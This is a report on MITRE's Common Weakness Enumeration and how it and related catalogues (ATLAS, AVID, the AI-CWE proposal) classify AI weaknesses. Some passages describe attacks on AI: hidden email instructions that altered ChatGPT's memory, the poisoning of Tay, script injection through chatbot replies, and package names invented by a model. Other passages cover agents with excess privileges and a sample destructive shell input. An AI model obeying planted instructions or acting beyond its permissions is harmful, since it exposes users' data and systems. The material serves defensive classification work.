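# The Common Weakness Enumeration as a Model for Classifying AI Weaknesses

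## What the Common Weakness Enumeration is and how it works

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public catalogue of the types of mistake that make software and hardware vulnerable to attack. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains it with help from companies, universities and public agencies. Each type has a number, a name and a definition, so that tool vendors and programmers mean the same thing by "CWE-89", for example. The current version, CWE 5.0, came out on 28 October 2026. It contains 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). Most of the rest of its 1,477 entries are views and groupings that organise the weaknesses.

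Groups that catalogue AI failures have borrowed from CWE and from the lists MITRE publishes alongside it. But MITRE built CWE around code that people write, and much of what an AI model does comes from training. Whether CWE suits AI depends a good deal on how it works for ordinary software.

### Attacks, vulnerabilities and weaknesses

Many websites keep their data in a database and query it in a language called SQL. The program ibProArcade, an add-on that put games on web forums, used such a database. In version 3.3.0 and earlier, a remote attacker could put SQL commands in a cookie (a small piece of data that the browser sends with each request), and the database would run them. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page of an open vulnerability database, lists the flaw as CVE-2008-0770.

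Sending the doctored cookie is the attack. The vulnerability is the flaw in ibProArcade, which is specific to that product and can be patched. The weakness is the programming mistake that caused the flaw. MITRE's *CWE-89* defines it as building an SQL command from outside input without neutralising the special elements that could change what the command does. Fifteen years later, a module for the online-shop system PrestaShop contained the same mistake, which no patch to ibProArcade could have fixed. GCVE gives that flaw, CVE-2023-36263, the same CWE-89 label.

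MITRE keeps separate lists for attacks, vulnerabilities and weaknesses, as its *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge* explains. Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification (CAPEC) covers what adversaries do. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives an identifier to each publicly disclosed vulnerability, and CWE covers the underlying conditions. People blur these distinctions in everyday speech. "SQL injection", for example, is the name of an attack, so CWE-89 is officially titled "Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in an SQL Command".

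The formal definition is broader than the example suggests. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines a weakness as any condition in a software, firmware, hardware or service component that could, in some circumstances, contribute to vulnerabilities, even if nobody can exploit it yet. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can exploit, harming the component's confidentiality, integrity or availability.

### From cases to types

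MITRE launched the CVE list in 1999 and sorted its records into rough groups for internal use. These groups were good enough for running CVE, but they were too coarse to describe what code-scanning tools could and could not find, as Martin, Christey and Jarzombek argued in *The Case for Common Flaw Enumeration* (2005). Vendors used different names for the same problem, and some names described the attack or the damage instead of the mistake.

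In *PLOVER* (the Preliminary List of Vulnerability Examples for Researchers), Christey (2006) complained that earlier classifications had focused on high-level theory and missed the variety of flaws in real products. Christey therefore took actual CVE records, worked out what had gone wrong in each, and sorted the results into 290 types under headings such as race conditions, numeric errors and cryptographic errors. The draft of 15 March 2006 gives the number of examples as over 1,400, while MITRE's *History* gives the more usual figure of over 1,500. Christey did not settle on one word for the thing being classified and called it a "WIFF", for weakness, idiosyncrasy, flaw or fault.

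The first public CWE draft appeared the same day. MITRE then merged in schemes from other sources, including the "Kingdoms" taxonomy from the security company Fortify and a list of "19 Deadly Sins" of programming. Version 1.0 followed in September 2008.

The most useful precedent for AI is MITRE's extension of the catalogue to hardware in 2020, which followed the discovery of flaws such as Rowhammer, Meltdown and Spectre. In Rowhammer, repeated access to one row of memory flips bits in neighbouring rows. Meltdown and Spectre leak data through the way processors execute instructions ahead of time. MITRE's *CWE VIEW* for hardware design includes some older entries, such as CWE-276 (incorrect default permissions), alongside entries that apply only to hardware. One of these, CWE-1248, covers semiconductor defects in security-sensitive logic, which can arise in manufacturing without any error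 in the code. The catalogue's idea of a weakness therefore already included more than programmers' errors before AI came up.

### What an entry contains

MITRE's *CWE-78* covers operating-system command injection, and its description has the same structure as that of CWE-89. The product builds an operating-system command from outside input and fails to neutralise the special elements in it. In one example, a web program lists a user's files by joining the text "ls -l /home/" to the user name it receives. If the user name is ";rm -rf /", the semicolon ends the first command and the system then runs the second, which deletes the file system.

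Under "modes of introduction", MITRE places the mistake in the implementation phase, when programmers write the code. According to the entry, an attacker can read and alter data, crash the product and hide their activity, since the malicious commands seem to come from the application itself. The entry also lists examples from real products, such as one that let remote users run commands by creating a file with shell characters in its path.

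According to MITRE, automated analysis of the source code often finds the weakness, but it can raise false alarms when it fails to recognise a proper check, and it can miss cases where a third-party library invokes the command. MITRE rates testing a running product with many varied inputs as moderately effective and manual code review as highly effective.

The entry lists about twenty mitigations, each tied to a phase of development. The best ones remove the opportunity for the mistake. For example, a developer can call a library function instead of an external program, or use a function that takes each argument separately, so that a semicolon in an argument has no special meaning. A sandbox, which confines the program to a restricted environment, is rated "limited" because it reduces the damage without fixing the mistake. The entry ends with mapping notes on whether analysts may use it to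 label real vulnerabilities.

### Levels, views and compounds

CWE-78 is at the bottom of a path of four entries that starts at *CWE-707*, one of the most general in MITRE's catalogue, and passes through *CWE-74* and *CWE-77*.

| Entry | Level | What the product fails to neutralise | Use as a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-707 | Pillar | Any structured message or data | Discouraged |
| CWE-74 | Class | Input to a command, data structure or record for another component | Discouraged |
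| CWE-77 | Class | Input to a command in any command language | Allowed after careful review |
| CWE-78 | Base | Input to an operating-system command | Allowed |

Lower levels of the CWE hierarchy describe the same mistake but narrow what it affects. MITRE defines the levels by how many of five dimensions a description specifies: behaviour, property, technology, language and resource. A class specifies one or two, a base two or three, and a variant, the most specific level, three to five. CWE-467, the use of C's sizeof() on a pointer type, is a variant, and it makes sense only in languages that have pointers. The ranges overlap, so the boundaries between levels are not strict, and one class can be above another in the hierarchy, as CWE-74 is above CWE-77.

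A view is a selection of entries for one purpose. View-1000 arranges every weakness in a deep tree under ten pillars, while the software development view has about 400 in two layers. The same weakness can have different parents in different views. For example, CWE-78 is a direct child of CWE-74 in View-1003, a smaller set of about 130 weaknesses for labelling published vulnerabilities. Groupings, which MITRE called categories until CWE 5.0, collect entries that share a characteristic. These groupings are not themselves weaknesses, so analysts must never use one to label a vulnerability.

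Some vulnerabilities depend on more than one weakness. In a chain, one weakness creates the conditions for the next. For example, a program calculates how much memory to reserve, but the result is too large for the variable to hold and wraps round to a small number. The program then reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it. This sequence, an integer overflow leading to a buffer overflow, is common enough to have its own number, CWE-680. Analysts look for the first error in a chain because it is the root cause. A composite requires several weaknesses at once. Symlink following (CWE-61), in which an attacker plants a link that redirects a program to the wrong file, requires a predictable name, loose permissions and a race condition, so fixing any one of them stops the attack.

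### Labelling a real vulnerability

Root-cause mapping matches a vulnerability to the right CWE entry. This is difficult mainly because CVE records mostly describe things other than the weakness. MITRE's *CVE → CWE "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* counts "missing authentication" as a description of a weakness, but not phrases like "execute malicious code", which gives the result, or "unauthenticated remote attacker", which gives a precondition.

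MITRE's *CVE → CWE Mapping Guidance* works through a CVE record whose description blames "improper access control". Searching for those words leads to CWE-284, which fits but is nearly useless because it is a pillar. The analyst then opens the Excellium advisory cited in the record and finds that the software "does not perform the authorization checks". That points to CWE-285, Improper Authorization. In CWE, "improper" covers both missing and incorrect checks. Here the check is missing, so the analyst moves down to CWE-862, Missing Authorization, and stops there because none of its children fits better.

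According to the advisory, the files also have identifiers that go up by one each time, so an attacker can guess them all. This is a separate weakness, CWE-340, so the final classification is a chain of CWE-862 and CWE-340. MITRE notes that the analyst had to know the jargon already and infer that "incremental" meant "predictable". Someone who read only the CVE description would have mapped the vulnerability only to the pillar.

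### What the labels add up to

With enough labelled records it becomes possible to count causes. MITRE does this every year in its Top 25 list of dangerous software weaknesses, and MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) gives the procedure. The dataset had 39,080 CVE records published between June 2024 and June 2025. Each weakness X receives a frequency score and a severity score:

Fr(X) = (count(X) − min count) / (max count − min count)

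Sv(X) = (average CVSS(X) − min CVSS) / (max CVSS − min CVSS)

Score(X) = Fr(X) × Sv(X) × 100

CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, is a standard measure of severity. A weakness halfway up the frequency scale and four-fifths of the way up the severity scale scores 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 = 40. Because the formula multiplies frequency by severity, the rarest weakness scores zero however much harm it does. MITRE intends this, because it does not want the list to highlight mistakes that developers are not making. Cross-site scripting (CWE-79), a failure to neutralise input that goes into a web page, is the first entry in MITRE's *Weaknesses in the 2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*.

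The counts depend on the labels, which are not very accurate. MITRE's automated checks flagged 9,468 records, 24% of the total, either because the label was too abstract or commonly misused or because keywords in the description suggested a different one. MITRE sent these records to the 281 organisations that had published them, along with suggestions from a language model, and received answers on 2,459. One publisher, with 1,884 records, had often attached both the right specific entry and its more general parent, which counted the same flaw twice and pushed abstract entries up the ranking. MITRE removed the parents. It also reviewed 738 of the records it had published itself as the publisher of last resort. However, it checked only a prioritised part of the records that other publishers had not answered on, so a fair number of doubtful labels probably went into the ranking unchanged.

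Before 2025, MITRE converted every label to its nearest ancestor in View-1003 and dropped labels that had none, which further distorted the list. The 2025 list was the first to use the labels as given, so some of the movement between editions may come from the change of method rather than from what programmers did.

### What a weakness class promises

Even with imperfect labels, a good class is useful because it lets people draw conclusions about products nobody has examined yet. The same cause should turn up in programs that share no code, as it did in a games add-on and a shop module fifteen years apart. Testers should have a way to look for it, and developers should have a way to avoid it. MITRE includes both of these requirements in its definition of a base weakness, which must have enough detail to "infer specific methods for detection and prevention". Command injection easily meets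 this definition. In C, a programmer can replace system(), which takes the whole command as one string, with execl(), which takes the arguments one by one, and the same advice applies to any C program that builds commands this way.

The promise holds best for mistakes that are wrong in any product, such as buffer overflows. Whether a product has too little randomness, however, depends on its use. MITRE notes in the glossary that the amount needed to choose a greeting message is not enough for a cryptographic key. MITRE also discourages the popular term "business logic" for flaws that only someone who knows the product's purpose can tell from legitimate behaviour. Automated code analysis may well miss such flaws because the program runs without any clear error.

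## What ATLAS, AVID and the AI-CWE proposal took from the security catalogues

Three projects have tried to bring the methods of the security catalogues to AI, but only the smallest, the AI-CWE proposal, is modelled on CWE. It consists of four broad classes and a sample entry. MITRE's ATLAS copies the structure of ATT&CK, a catalogue of what attackers do. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) draws on ATT&CK, ATLAS and the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a US government service that adds severity scores and CWE labels to CVE records.

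### ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks

ATT&CK divides an attack on a computer network into tactics, which are the attacker's goals at each stage, and techniques, which are ways of reaching them. Stealing account names and passwords is a tactic, for example, and recording a victim's keystrokes is a technique for it. In 2020 MITRE and Microsoft, with partners such as Bosch, IBM and NVIDIA, applied this scheme to machine learning in the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. According to Law of the University of South Australia, they renamed it ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) a year later. MITRE says that traditional security models remain essential but do not fully cover the attack paths that AI introduces.

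ATLAS started with 16 tactics, 14 of which MITRE (2021) had imported directly from ATT&CK. In MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the July 2026 edition of the data, 14 of the 16 tactics still link to an ATT&CK counterpart. The other two are gaining access to an AI model and preparing an attack on it, for instance by training a substitute model to practise on.

ATLAS has grown quickly, from 47 techniques and sub-techniques at its launch to 112 by September 2025, according to figures in MITRE's *Updates* (2025). In August 2026, EC-Council, which trains and certifies security staff, put the number at 170, apparently including sub-techniques. It also counted 35 mitigations (measures defenders can take) and 57 case studies. EC-Council's figures may be a few months old, since the case studies in the July data are already numbered up to 68.

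A case study breaks an incident or an exercise by researchers into steps and links each step to a technique and a tactic. MITRE also grades techniques by the evidence behind them, from "feasible" (worked only in research) through "demonstrated" to "realized".

Much of the recent material concerns AI agents, in which a language model takes actions such as sending email or running commands. MITRE developed a set of agent techniques with the security company Zenity in autumn 2025. One of these, *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, covers planting instructions in an agent's memory or conversation so that its behaviour changes persistently. Researchers at the company Radware demonstrated something similar on ChatGPT by sending an email with hidden instructions to a connected inbox. ChatGPT followed the instructions when the user later asked for help with the inbox. The instructions also altered ChatGPT's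 stored memories, so that it would fetch and obey another of the attacker's emails in later conversations.

Cunningham (2026), of MITRE, announced further techniques, mitigations and case studies, and material for emulating attacks. MITRE (2026) also mapped incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can act without continuous supervision, and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. A defender who blocks one may stop several attacks at once. ATT&CK has also begun to cover AI. Version 20, released in October 2026, includes AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

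ATLAS took very little from CWE. MITRE's *ATLAS Data* lists its main contents as tactics, techniques, mitigations and case studies, with no list of weaknesses. Some case studies do describe causes in their prose. One describes a flaw in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's framework for building agents, where a search plugin used eval(), a function that runs text as code, on text that an attacker could influence. CWE lists ordinary programming mistakes like this one. But the structured part of an ATLAS case study links it to techniques, so readers can't use those links to find every case with the same mistake.

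### AVID, a collection of failures

AVID is a project of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, an American non-profit. AVID's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explains that ATLAS covers deliberate attacks, while AVID also covers unintended failures. AVID's definition of an AI vulnerability includes demographic bias, incomplete or poor datasets, and high sensitivity to small changes in the input. CWE's makers would probably call some of these weaknesses rather than vulnerabilities, since a poor dataset can lead to many different failures.

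*Introducing AVID v0.1*, the launch announcement by AVID's founder, Majumdar, describes the taxonomy as analogous in spirit to ATT&CK and ATLAS. AVID's *Introduction* to the database presents it as an extension of, and a bridge between, the NVD, the ATLAS case studies and the AI Incident Database, a collection of reports on AI systems that failed in use. Neither document mentions CWE, but AVID is indirectly connected to it because AVID's software can import NVD records, which carry CWE labels.

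AVID's *Taxonomy Library* describes two views of the taxonomy. The effect view, intended for auditors, sorts failures into three domains (security, ethics and performance), each with categories and subcategories. The lifecycle view, intended for developers, places a failure at one of six stages: business understanding, data understanding, data preparation, model development, evaluation or deployment. AVID took these stages from CRISP-DM, a widely used description of how data-mining projects proceed.

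The lifecycle view comes closest to CWE, because a CWE entry also gives the phase in which a mistake enters the product. The effect view instead classifies failures by the damage they do, a practice that Martin, Christey and Jarzombek had criticised in older names for flaws. Classifying by damage suits an auditor who has to assess risk but gives a developer less idea of what to fix.

AVID originally stored two kinds of record. A vulnerability is high-level evidence that an AI system can fail in a certain way, and Majumdar compares it to a CVE record. A report documents one example of that failure, often with measurements. OECD's *AI Vulnerability Database*, an entry in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, illustrates this with gender bias in the language model bert-base-uncased. The bias is vulnerability AVID-2022-V001, which has two reports, each measuring the bias in a different context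 with its own metric and dataset. Even the vulnerability record covers only one model. If another model had the same bias for the same reason, AVID could assign both to the same category of harm, but it would have no entry for the shared cause.

In 2026 AVID narrowed its scope to general-purpose AI: generative models with downloadable weights, services such as ChatGPT and Claude, developer tools, and the applications and agents built with them. Majumdar's *What's New in AVID* lists 277 new reports, drawn from published CVEs, automated tests of language models and company submissions. One example is an authorization bypass, a familiar type of software flaw, in a tool called Lunary.

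AVID has stopped adding vulnerabilities and now files every new submission as a report because, according to Majumdar, the community has not yet agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. By contrast, CVE could assign identifiers for years before CWE existed because people broadly agreed on what counted as a security flaw, even when they disagreed about how to classify flaws.

The rebuild also changed the role of AVID's own taxonomy. It used to classify every record, but is now one of several options in a Taxonomy Library, where users can also choose ATLAS techniques, severity scores or their own scheme. The stated reason is that "no single taxonomy captures the full spectrum of what could go wrong". A security team, a policy team and an engineer need different categories, and the library lets all of them work from the same evidence.

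CWE's views also serve different readers, but they all draw on one set of weaknesses. AVID keeps the cases fixed and lets the classes vary, which is reasonable while nobody knows which classes are right. But if one team labels failures by ATLAS technique and another by regulatory category, they cannot add up their labels to find the most common cause, as MITRE does for the Top 25.

### The AI-CWE proposal

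In *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024), Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli of the University of Hawaii argue that CWE suits static flaws in code but cannot fully capture weaknesses that come from data and complex algorithms. They propose an AI-CWE as part of a plan for an AI vulnerability database with its own identifiers and severity scores. Even this proposal builds partly on a catalogue of attacks, their earlier "AI/ML ATT&CK framework".

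The AI-CWE has four classes:

- validation that is too weak to keep malicious samples out of the system
- data handling that lacks robust filtering and normalisation, so that noise and small perturbations get through
- learning algorithms that are not resilient to inputs crafted to mislead them
- missing or deficient privacy safeguards, such as encryption, anonymisation and access control

The sample entry, AI-CWE-100, belongs to the data-handling class. Its layout closely follows that of a CWE entry, so it is easy to compare with CWE-78, the entry for operating-system command injection.

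| Field | CWE-78 | AI-CWE-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Failing to neutralise special elements in a command | Inadequate filtering of input |
| When it enters the product | Implementation | Inference (when the trained model is in use) |
| Related entries | Child of CWE-77 | None |
| Mitigation | About twenty, such as calling a library function instead of an external program | Detecting adversarial inputs and reconstructing the input |

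The "inference" in the second row is odd because that is when the attacker supplies the doctored input, but the developers must have left out the filter earlier. Fazelnia and colleagues also describe a defence against poisoned training data, which they say addresses "Inadequate Input Filtering". That defence operates before or during training, so the same label covers two attacks that happen at different stages and have different remedies.

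The classes also overlap. An image altered slightly to fool a classifier could come under validation, data handling or the learning algorithm, depending on where one thinks the defence should have been. CWE already covers much of the privacy class, for example with its entry for missing authorization.

A more promising worked example in the paper covers membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The attacker trains imitation models on similar data, learns how their outputs differ between records they have seen and records they have not, and looks for the same difference in the target model's outputs. Fazelnia and colleagues label the weakness "lack of appropriate privacy safeguard". In a separate field, they give the root cause, which is that the service reveals its full list of prediction scores. A developer could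 act on this by showing only the top few results or rounding the scores. In CWE the weakness label is supposed to identify the root cause, so the AI-CWE label should contain what they put in the separate field.

The paper names no organisation that maintains or uses the AI-CWE. With one sample entry, there is not much yet for anyone to adopt.

### One incident in both databases

Tay was a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Users of the forum 4chan bombarded it with abusive messages, it began to produce similar language, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. The ATLAS case study divides the incident into four steps.

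| Tactic | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI Model Access | The attackers could talk to Tay through Twitter messages |
| Initial Access | Tay used its conversations as training data, and the attackers coordinated to exploit this |
| Persistence | They sent racist and offensive language repeatedly and used a "repeat after me" command, which skewed the data |
| Impact | Tay produced such language unprompted in conversations with innocent users |

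The technique in the third step is MITRE's *Poison Training Data*, which covers changing training data or its labels. ATLAS links the case to AVID's record of it, AVID-2022-v013. AVID tags its vulnerabilities, including Tay, by the domain and subcategory of the failure and by the lifecycle stage.

Neither set of labels identifies the mistake that made the attack possible, and there are several candidates. TechBeacon's *Adversarial machine learning* blames the bot's repetition of comments, which it calls "a major design flaw". If that was the main problem, removing a command might have fixed it. But according to ATLAS, Tay also learned from the abuse, in which case Microsoft needed to check users' messages before training on them. A filter on what Tay posted might have prevented the harm in either case. Microsoft had tested Tay "under a variety of conditions", according to a company statement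 quoted in O'Reilly's *Chatbots Breaking Bad*, but the aim was to make talking to it a positive experience, which is different from testing it against a coordinated attack.

An analyst labelling an ordinary vulnerability would look for the first error in this chain. For Tay that was arguably the decision to train on unchecked messages from strangers, which could also endanger chatbots that have no "repeat after me" command. The AI-CWE at least covers that decision, but it fits both the validation class and the data-handling class, and neither would help a developer much in deciding what to change.

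### Pispa and Halunen's review

In 2024, *A Comprehensive Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Taxonomy*, a review by Pispa and Halunen from Finland's National Defence University, examined AVID, ATLAS and four other works. It found all the existing frameworks inadequate, though some of its criticisms hold up better today than others.

Pispa and Halunen's main objection to AVID is that it considers only the development of a model and leaves out problems that arise after deployment, such as a sensor that degrades. But deployment is the sixth stage of AVID's lifecycle view, and the launch version also drew on CRISP-DM, so the objection was probably too strong when they made it. A narrower objection still holds, because AVID has no separate stage for maintaining or retraining a system in use. They admired such a stage in a framework from the EU's cybersecurity agency.

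They also found some of AVID's categories too broad ("environmental safety") or too narrow ("excessive queries"), and asked what vulnerability a third category, the lack of a global explanation for a model's decisions, was meant to describe. An unexplained decision may be undesirable, but the category does not identify a mistake or a way to exploit one. Since the rebuild, users who dislike these categories can choose another taxonomy, so the complaint is less pressing, but it has not been resolved.

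Pispa and Halunen acknowledge that ATLAS was never meant to classify vulnerabilities. They argue that it would do so badly, because one vulnerability can enable several attacks and would need several entries. The Tay case supports this argument, since ATLAS describes a single failure with four techniques. They also object that some techniques are just the intended use of a product. The first step in the Tay case, sending the chatbot a message on Twitter, is an example. Their third objection is that ATLAS is too detailed to show at a glance which parts of a system are vulnerable. This objection has become stronger as the number of techniques has grown.

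Pispa and Halunen instead propose a taxonomy with three parts. An analyst records the phase that the vulnerability affects (development, training or deployment), then the qualities it undermines, such as accuracy, fairness or safety, and then rates its effect on a seven-step scale. The scale runs from a system that still works correctly to one that an attacker can direct beyond its normal bounds. They tried the taxonomy on published attacks rather than on flaws in particular products, partly because public databases lacked the necessary information.

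In one of these attacks, researchers altered road signs so that image classifiers mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs. Pispa and Halunen assign it to the deployment phase, list accuracy and safety as the damaged qualities, and rate the effect as unintended, undirected action within the system's normal bounds. An engineer would learn from this when the attack takes place and how bad it could be. But the classifier became sensitive to such alterations before deployment, and the taxonomy has no entry for whatever in the classifier's data, design or training caused that sensitivity.

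## Software weaknesses that recur in AI products, and CWE's entries for them

Much of an AI product is ordinary software. A chatbot needs a web page and a login system, and an agent also needs code that opens files or runs commands. CWE already had entries for mistakes in such code. In version 4.20, released in April 2026, MITRE gathered the most relevant ones into a view for AI products, CWE-1448, along with the few entries it had written specifically for AI.

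### The AI view

MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* lists 17 of the 944 weaknesses then in CWE. It groups them into weaknesses specific to AI (4 entries) and general software weaknesses (16 entries), with three entries in both groups.

| Where the view puts them | Weaknesses |
|---|---|
| Specific to AI only | CWE-1039 (inputs altered to fool a classifier) |
| Both groupings | CWE-1426 (unchecked model output), CWE-1427 (prompt injection), CWE-1434 (inference settings) |
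| General only | 13 entries, including command injection, cross-site scripting, path traversal and missing authorization |

According to MITRE's *General Software Weaknesses that Appear in Products that Use or Support AI/ML*, the weaknesses in that grouping also turn up frequently in products without AI. Oddly, the grouping includes CWE-1426, which applies only to products that use generative AI. Perhaps MITRE wanted people who open only the general list to find the AI entries too. Of the 17 weaknesses in the grouping, 13 are ordinary ones that existed long before chatbots.

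MITRE picked the entries and did not count vulnerabilities, so 13 out of 17 is not the share of AI vulnerabilities that have ordinary causes. MITRE does note that many publicly reported AI flaws result from common software weaknesses. It wrote no new weaknesses for version 4.20, so the view only regroups existing CWE entries. Developers can use the view as a reading list, as can customers who want to ask a supplier about secure code.

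Analysts can't use groupings as labels, so MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* advises them to consider whether a weakness is unique to AI or a general one that appears in AI software.

### How ordinary mistakes get into AI products

A program that loads a downloaded model has to turn the file back into objects in memory, which is called deserialization. Pickle, Python's built-in format for this, allows a file to contain instructions that run during loading, so a model file from an untrusted source can take over the computer that opens it. CWE-502 covers any product that deserializes untrusted data without ensuring that the result will be valid. A web application that unpickles a visitor's cookie has the same weakness. Using a format that can hold only data fixes both, and this is easy enough for a model because most of the file is numbers.

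Path traversal (CWE-22) is just as familiar. A program that should open files in only one folder joins the folder's path to a file name it receives. If the name contains "../", which means "go up one folder", the program may open a file somewhere else. In an AI agent, the name may come from the model, which may have taken it from an attacker's web page. The developer can still fix this in the usual way, by working out the final path and refusing to open anything outside the folder.

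Code injection (CWE-94) fits AI products less well. If a product asks a model for a formula and runs whatever it returns, anyone who can influence the model's input may be able to influence the code. The eval() flaw in Semantic Kernel belongs to a narrower entry in the view, CWE-95, and the programmers could have avoided using eval(). But a coding assistant is supposed to run code that a model has written. Its developers can't remove that step, so they have to rely more on measures such as sandboxes, which only limit the damage.

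CWE-250, "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", covers products that perform an operation with more privileges than it needs. MITRE now lists "Excessive Agency" as an alternate term for this weakness. Security specialists use that term for AI agents that can do more than their task requires, such as an assistant that only summarises email but has permission to send and delete it.

Treating the two as the same weakness seems right for the email assistant but works less well for a general-purpose agent. CWE-250 still describes the mistake, though it is harder to tell when someone has made it. A programmer can usually work out the minimum privileges of a backup program from what the program does, whereas the privileges a general-purpose agent needs depend on what its user asks for next. A developer may therefore have to grant the agent access for each task or ask the user to approve risky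 actions.

### From a chatbot's reply to a hijacked browser

In June 2024 the bug-reporting platform huntr.dev published CVE-2024-3402, a stored cross-site scripting (XSS) flaw in ChuanhuChatGPT, a web interface for ChatGPT. Its title there and in the official CVE list is *Stored XSS vulnerability in gaizhenbiao/chuanhuchatgpt* (MITRE, 2024).

The interface checked what users typed before passing it to the model, but it did not properly check the model's reply before putting it into a web page. If the reply contained JavaScript, the language of programs that run inside web pages, the browser would run the code instead of displaying it. An attacker might get a script into the reply with a request in plain English, which would contain no code for the input check to catch.

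The flaw was of the "stored" kind, meaning that the program kept the malicious text and later showed it to other people. The script then ran in their browsers, which the attacker could potentially hijack. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the NVD, analysed the flaw in September 2024, according to the change history on CVEFeed. It judged that the flaw was fairly easy to exploit over a network, but that an attacker would need some access to the system and some action by the victim. NIST listed all versions before 20240918 as affected.

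MITRE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* presents CVE-2024-3402 as a chain in which failure to validate the model's output (CWE-1426) leads to cross-site scripting (CWE-79). But NIST's *CVE-2024-3402 Detail* (2024) lists only CWE-79, which both NIST and huntr.dev chose. Under MITRE's rule, the root cause is the first error in a chain, so the label should arguably have been CWE-1426.

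There is still a good case for CWE-79. In the chain from integer overflow to buffer overflow, the miscalculation and the bad write are separate events, but ChuanhuChatGPT may contain only one mistake that two entries describe. Its developers could have fixed it by encoding the reply, so that the browser shows a "<" as a character instead of treating it as the start of a command. This works whether the text comes from a person or a model, and programmers have used it against cross-site scripting for decades.

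The shorter label omits the language model's involvement, so anyone who counts AI vulnerabilities by their CWE labels will see this one only as another case of cross-site scripting.

### Unchecked output: CWE-1426

CWE-1426 applies when a product uses a generative AI component "whose behaviors and outputs cannot be directly controlled" and does not sufficiently check the output against its security, content or privacy policy. This very broad entry covers a script in a chatbot's reply and, if the operator's policy forbids it, an offensive joke. Only someone who knows the policy can recognise the weakness, a difficulty MITRE also sees in "business logic" flaws.

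The entry also has an unusual place in the hierarchy. Like CWE-78, it is a base weakness under the pillar CWE-707, but MITRE attached it to the pillar with no classes in between.

MITRE thinks the mistake arises when developers put too much trust in input filters and in model alignment (training a model to behave as intended). It suggests four mitigations:

- treat the output as untrusted and keep it in a part of the system without special privileges
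- use separate components, often called guardrails, to monitor and moderate the output
- use "semantic comparators", which recognise text that looks different but has a similar meaning
- include a good variety of good and bad examples in training

The first mitigation is solid advice, but it limits the damage more than it prevents bad output. The others make bad output less likely or easier to catch. None of them is as dependable as passing arguments separately is for preventing command injection. The entry doesn't rate the effectiveness of any of the four.

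CWE's Artificial Intelligence Working Group wrote the entry in June and July 2024. According to MITRE's *Working Groups (WGs) and Special Interest Groups (SIGs)*, people from the CWE and CVE communities set up the group to find and fill gaps in CWE's coverage of AI. Its members and the CWE leadership decided to publish quickly and improve the entry later, so it appeared in CWE 4.15 that July.

MITRE discourages analysts from using CWE-1426, "Improper Validation of Generative AI Output", as a label because the entry might still change considerably and people might misapply it to any problem that involves a model's output. MITRE wants analysts to look for a better-known weakness first. For example, if a product feeds a model's output directly to a component that runs it as code, the right label is CWE-94, which covers code injection. If the product should have encoded the output but didn't,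 the right label is CWE-116, "Improper Encoding or Escaping of Output".

That last piece of advice casts doubt on MITRE's own example, because ChuanhuChatGPT should have encoded its output. MITRE's recommendation to use CWE-77, command injection, for most prompt-injection attacks is out of date, because CWE now has a separate entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427. GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* reproduces the entry as it stood in April 2026, when this advice was unchanged and the label was still discouraged.

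Few people have used it. By July 2026 GCVE listed only three CVE records with the label, all from 2025:

| Record | Product | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-31363 | Mattermost, a workplace chat program | The product did not restrict which domains the model could contact, so an attacker could steal data through prompt injection |
| CVE-2025-62453 | GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code | Poor validation of AI output let an attacker bypass a security feature |
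| CVE-2025-55074 | Mattermost | An AI plugin did not enforce access permissions, so users could find out when others had read a channel |

The third record looks mislabeled. Its description is about permissions and does not mention model output, so one of CWE's authorization entries would probably fit better. The first resembles server-side request forgery (CWE-918), in which a server fetches an address without checking that it is an expected one. Microsoft's description of the second mostly repeats the name of CWE-1426, which makes the label hard to check. Three records are too few to show how common the weakness is, but they suggest that MITRE was right to worry about misuse.

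### Risky settings: CWE-1434

The next AI entry took longer. Lily Wong of MITRE submitted it in June 2024, and part of the working group met regularly from February to August 2025 to refine it. The CWE Program (2025) announced it as part of CWE 4.18 that September.

MITRE's *Insecure Setting of Generative AI/ML Model Inference Parameters* covers products whose settings make a generative model produce "an unacceptably high rate of erroneous or unexpected outputs". One such setting is temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. In MITRE's example, the developers of a coding assistant set the temperature to 1.5, on a scale from 0 to 2 with a default of 1, which makes the assistant much more likely to recommend software packages that do not exist.

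This is a security problem because a model may repeatedly generate the same nonexistent package name. An attacker can guess the name and publish a malicious package under it. When a user runs the assistant's code, their computer downloads the attacker's package.

MITRE's corrected version sets the temperature to 0.2. MITRE acknowledges that the model could still invent a package at that setting, and that too low a temperature makes the model worse at unusual problems. Developers have to find the best value by testing. MITRE therefore also recommends checking that each suggested package exists, is current and comes from a trusted party. This check seems the better defence because it works at any temperature.

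CWE-1434 has two parents in the main hierarchy, CWE-440, "Expected Behavior Violation", and CWE-665, "Improper Initialization". The second makes it look like an ordinary configuration error, and in some ways it is one, since a developer can find the setting in a file and change it without retraining the model. But a wrong file permission is usually wrong because of what it allows, whereas the right temperature depends on the task, and 1.5 might be fine for writing poems. The definition gives no threshold for "unacceptably high", so testers must decide what rate of errors a product can tolerate. MITRE rates such testing as moderately effective.

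The entry also confuses inference settings with training. It attributes effects on the "learning rate" and a failure to "converge during training" to inference parameters, but changing the temperature of a finished model affects neither. A developer could reasonably wonder whether a badly trained model counts as an example.

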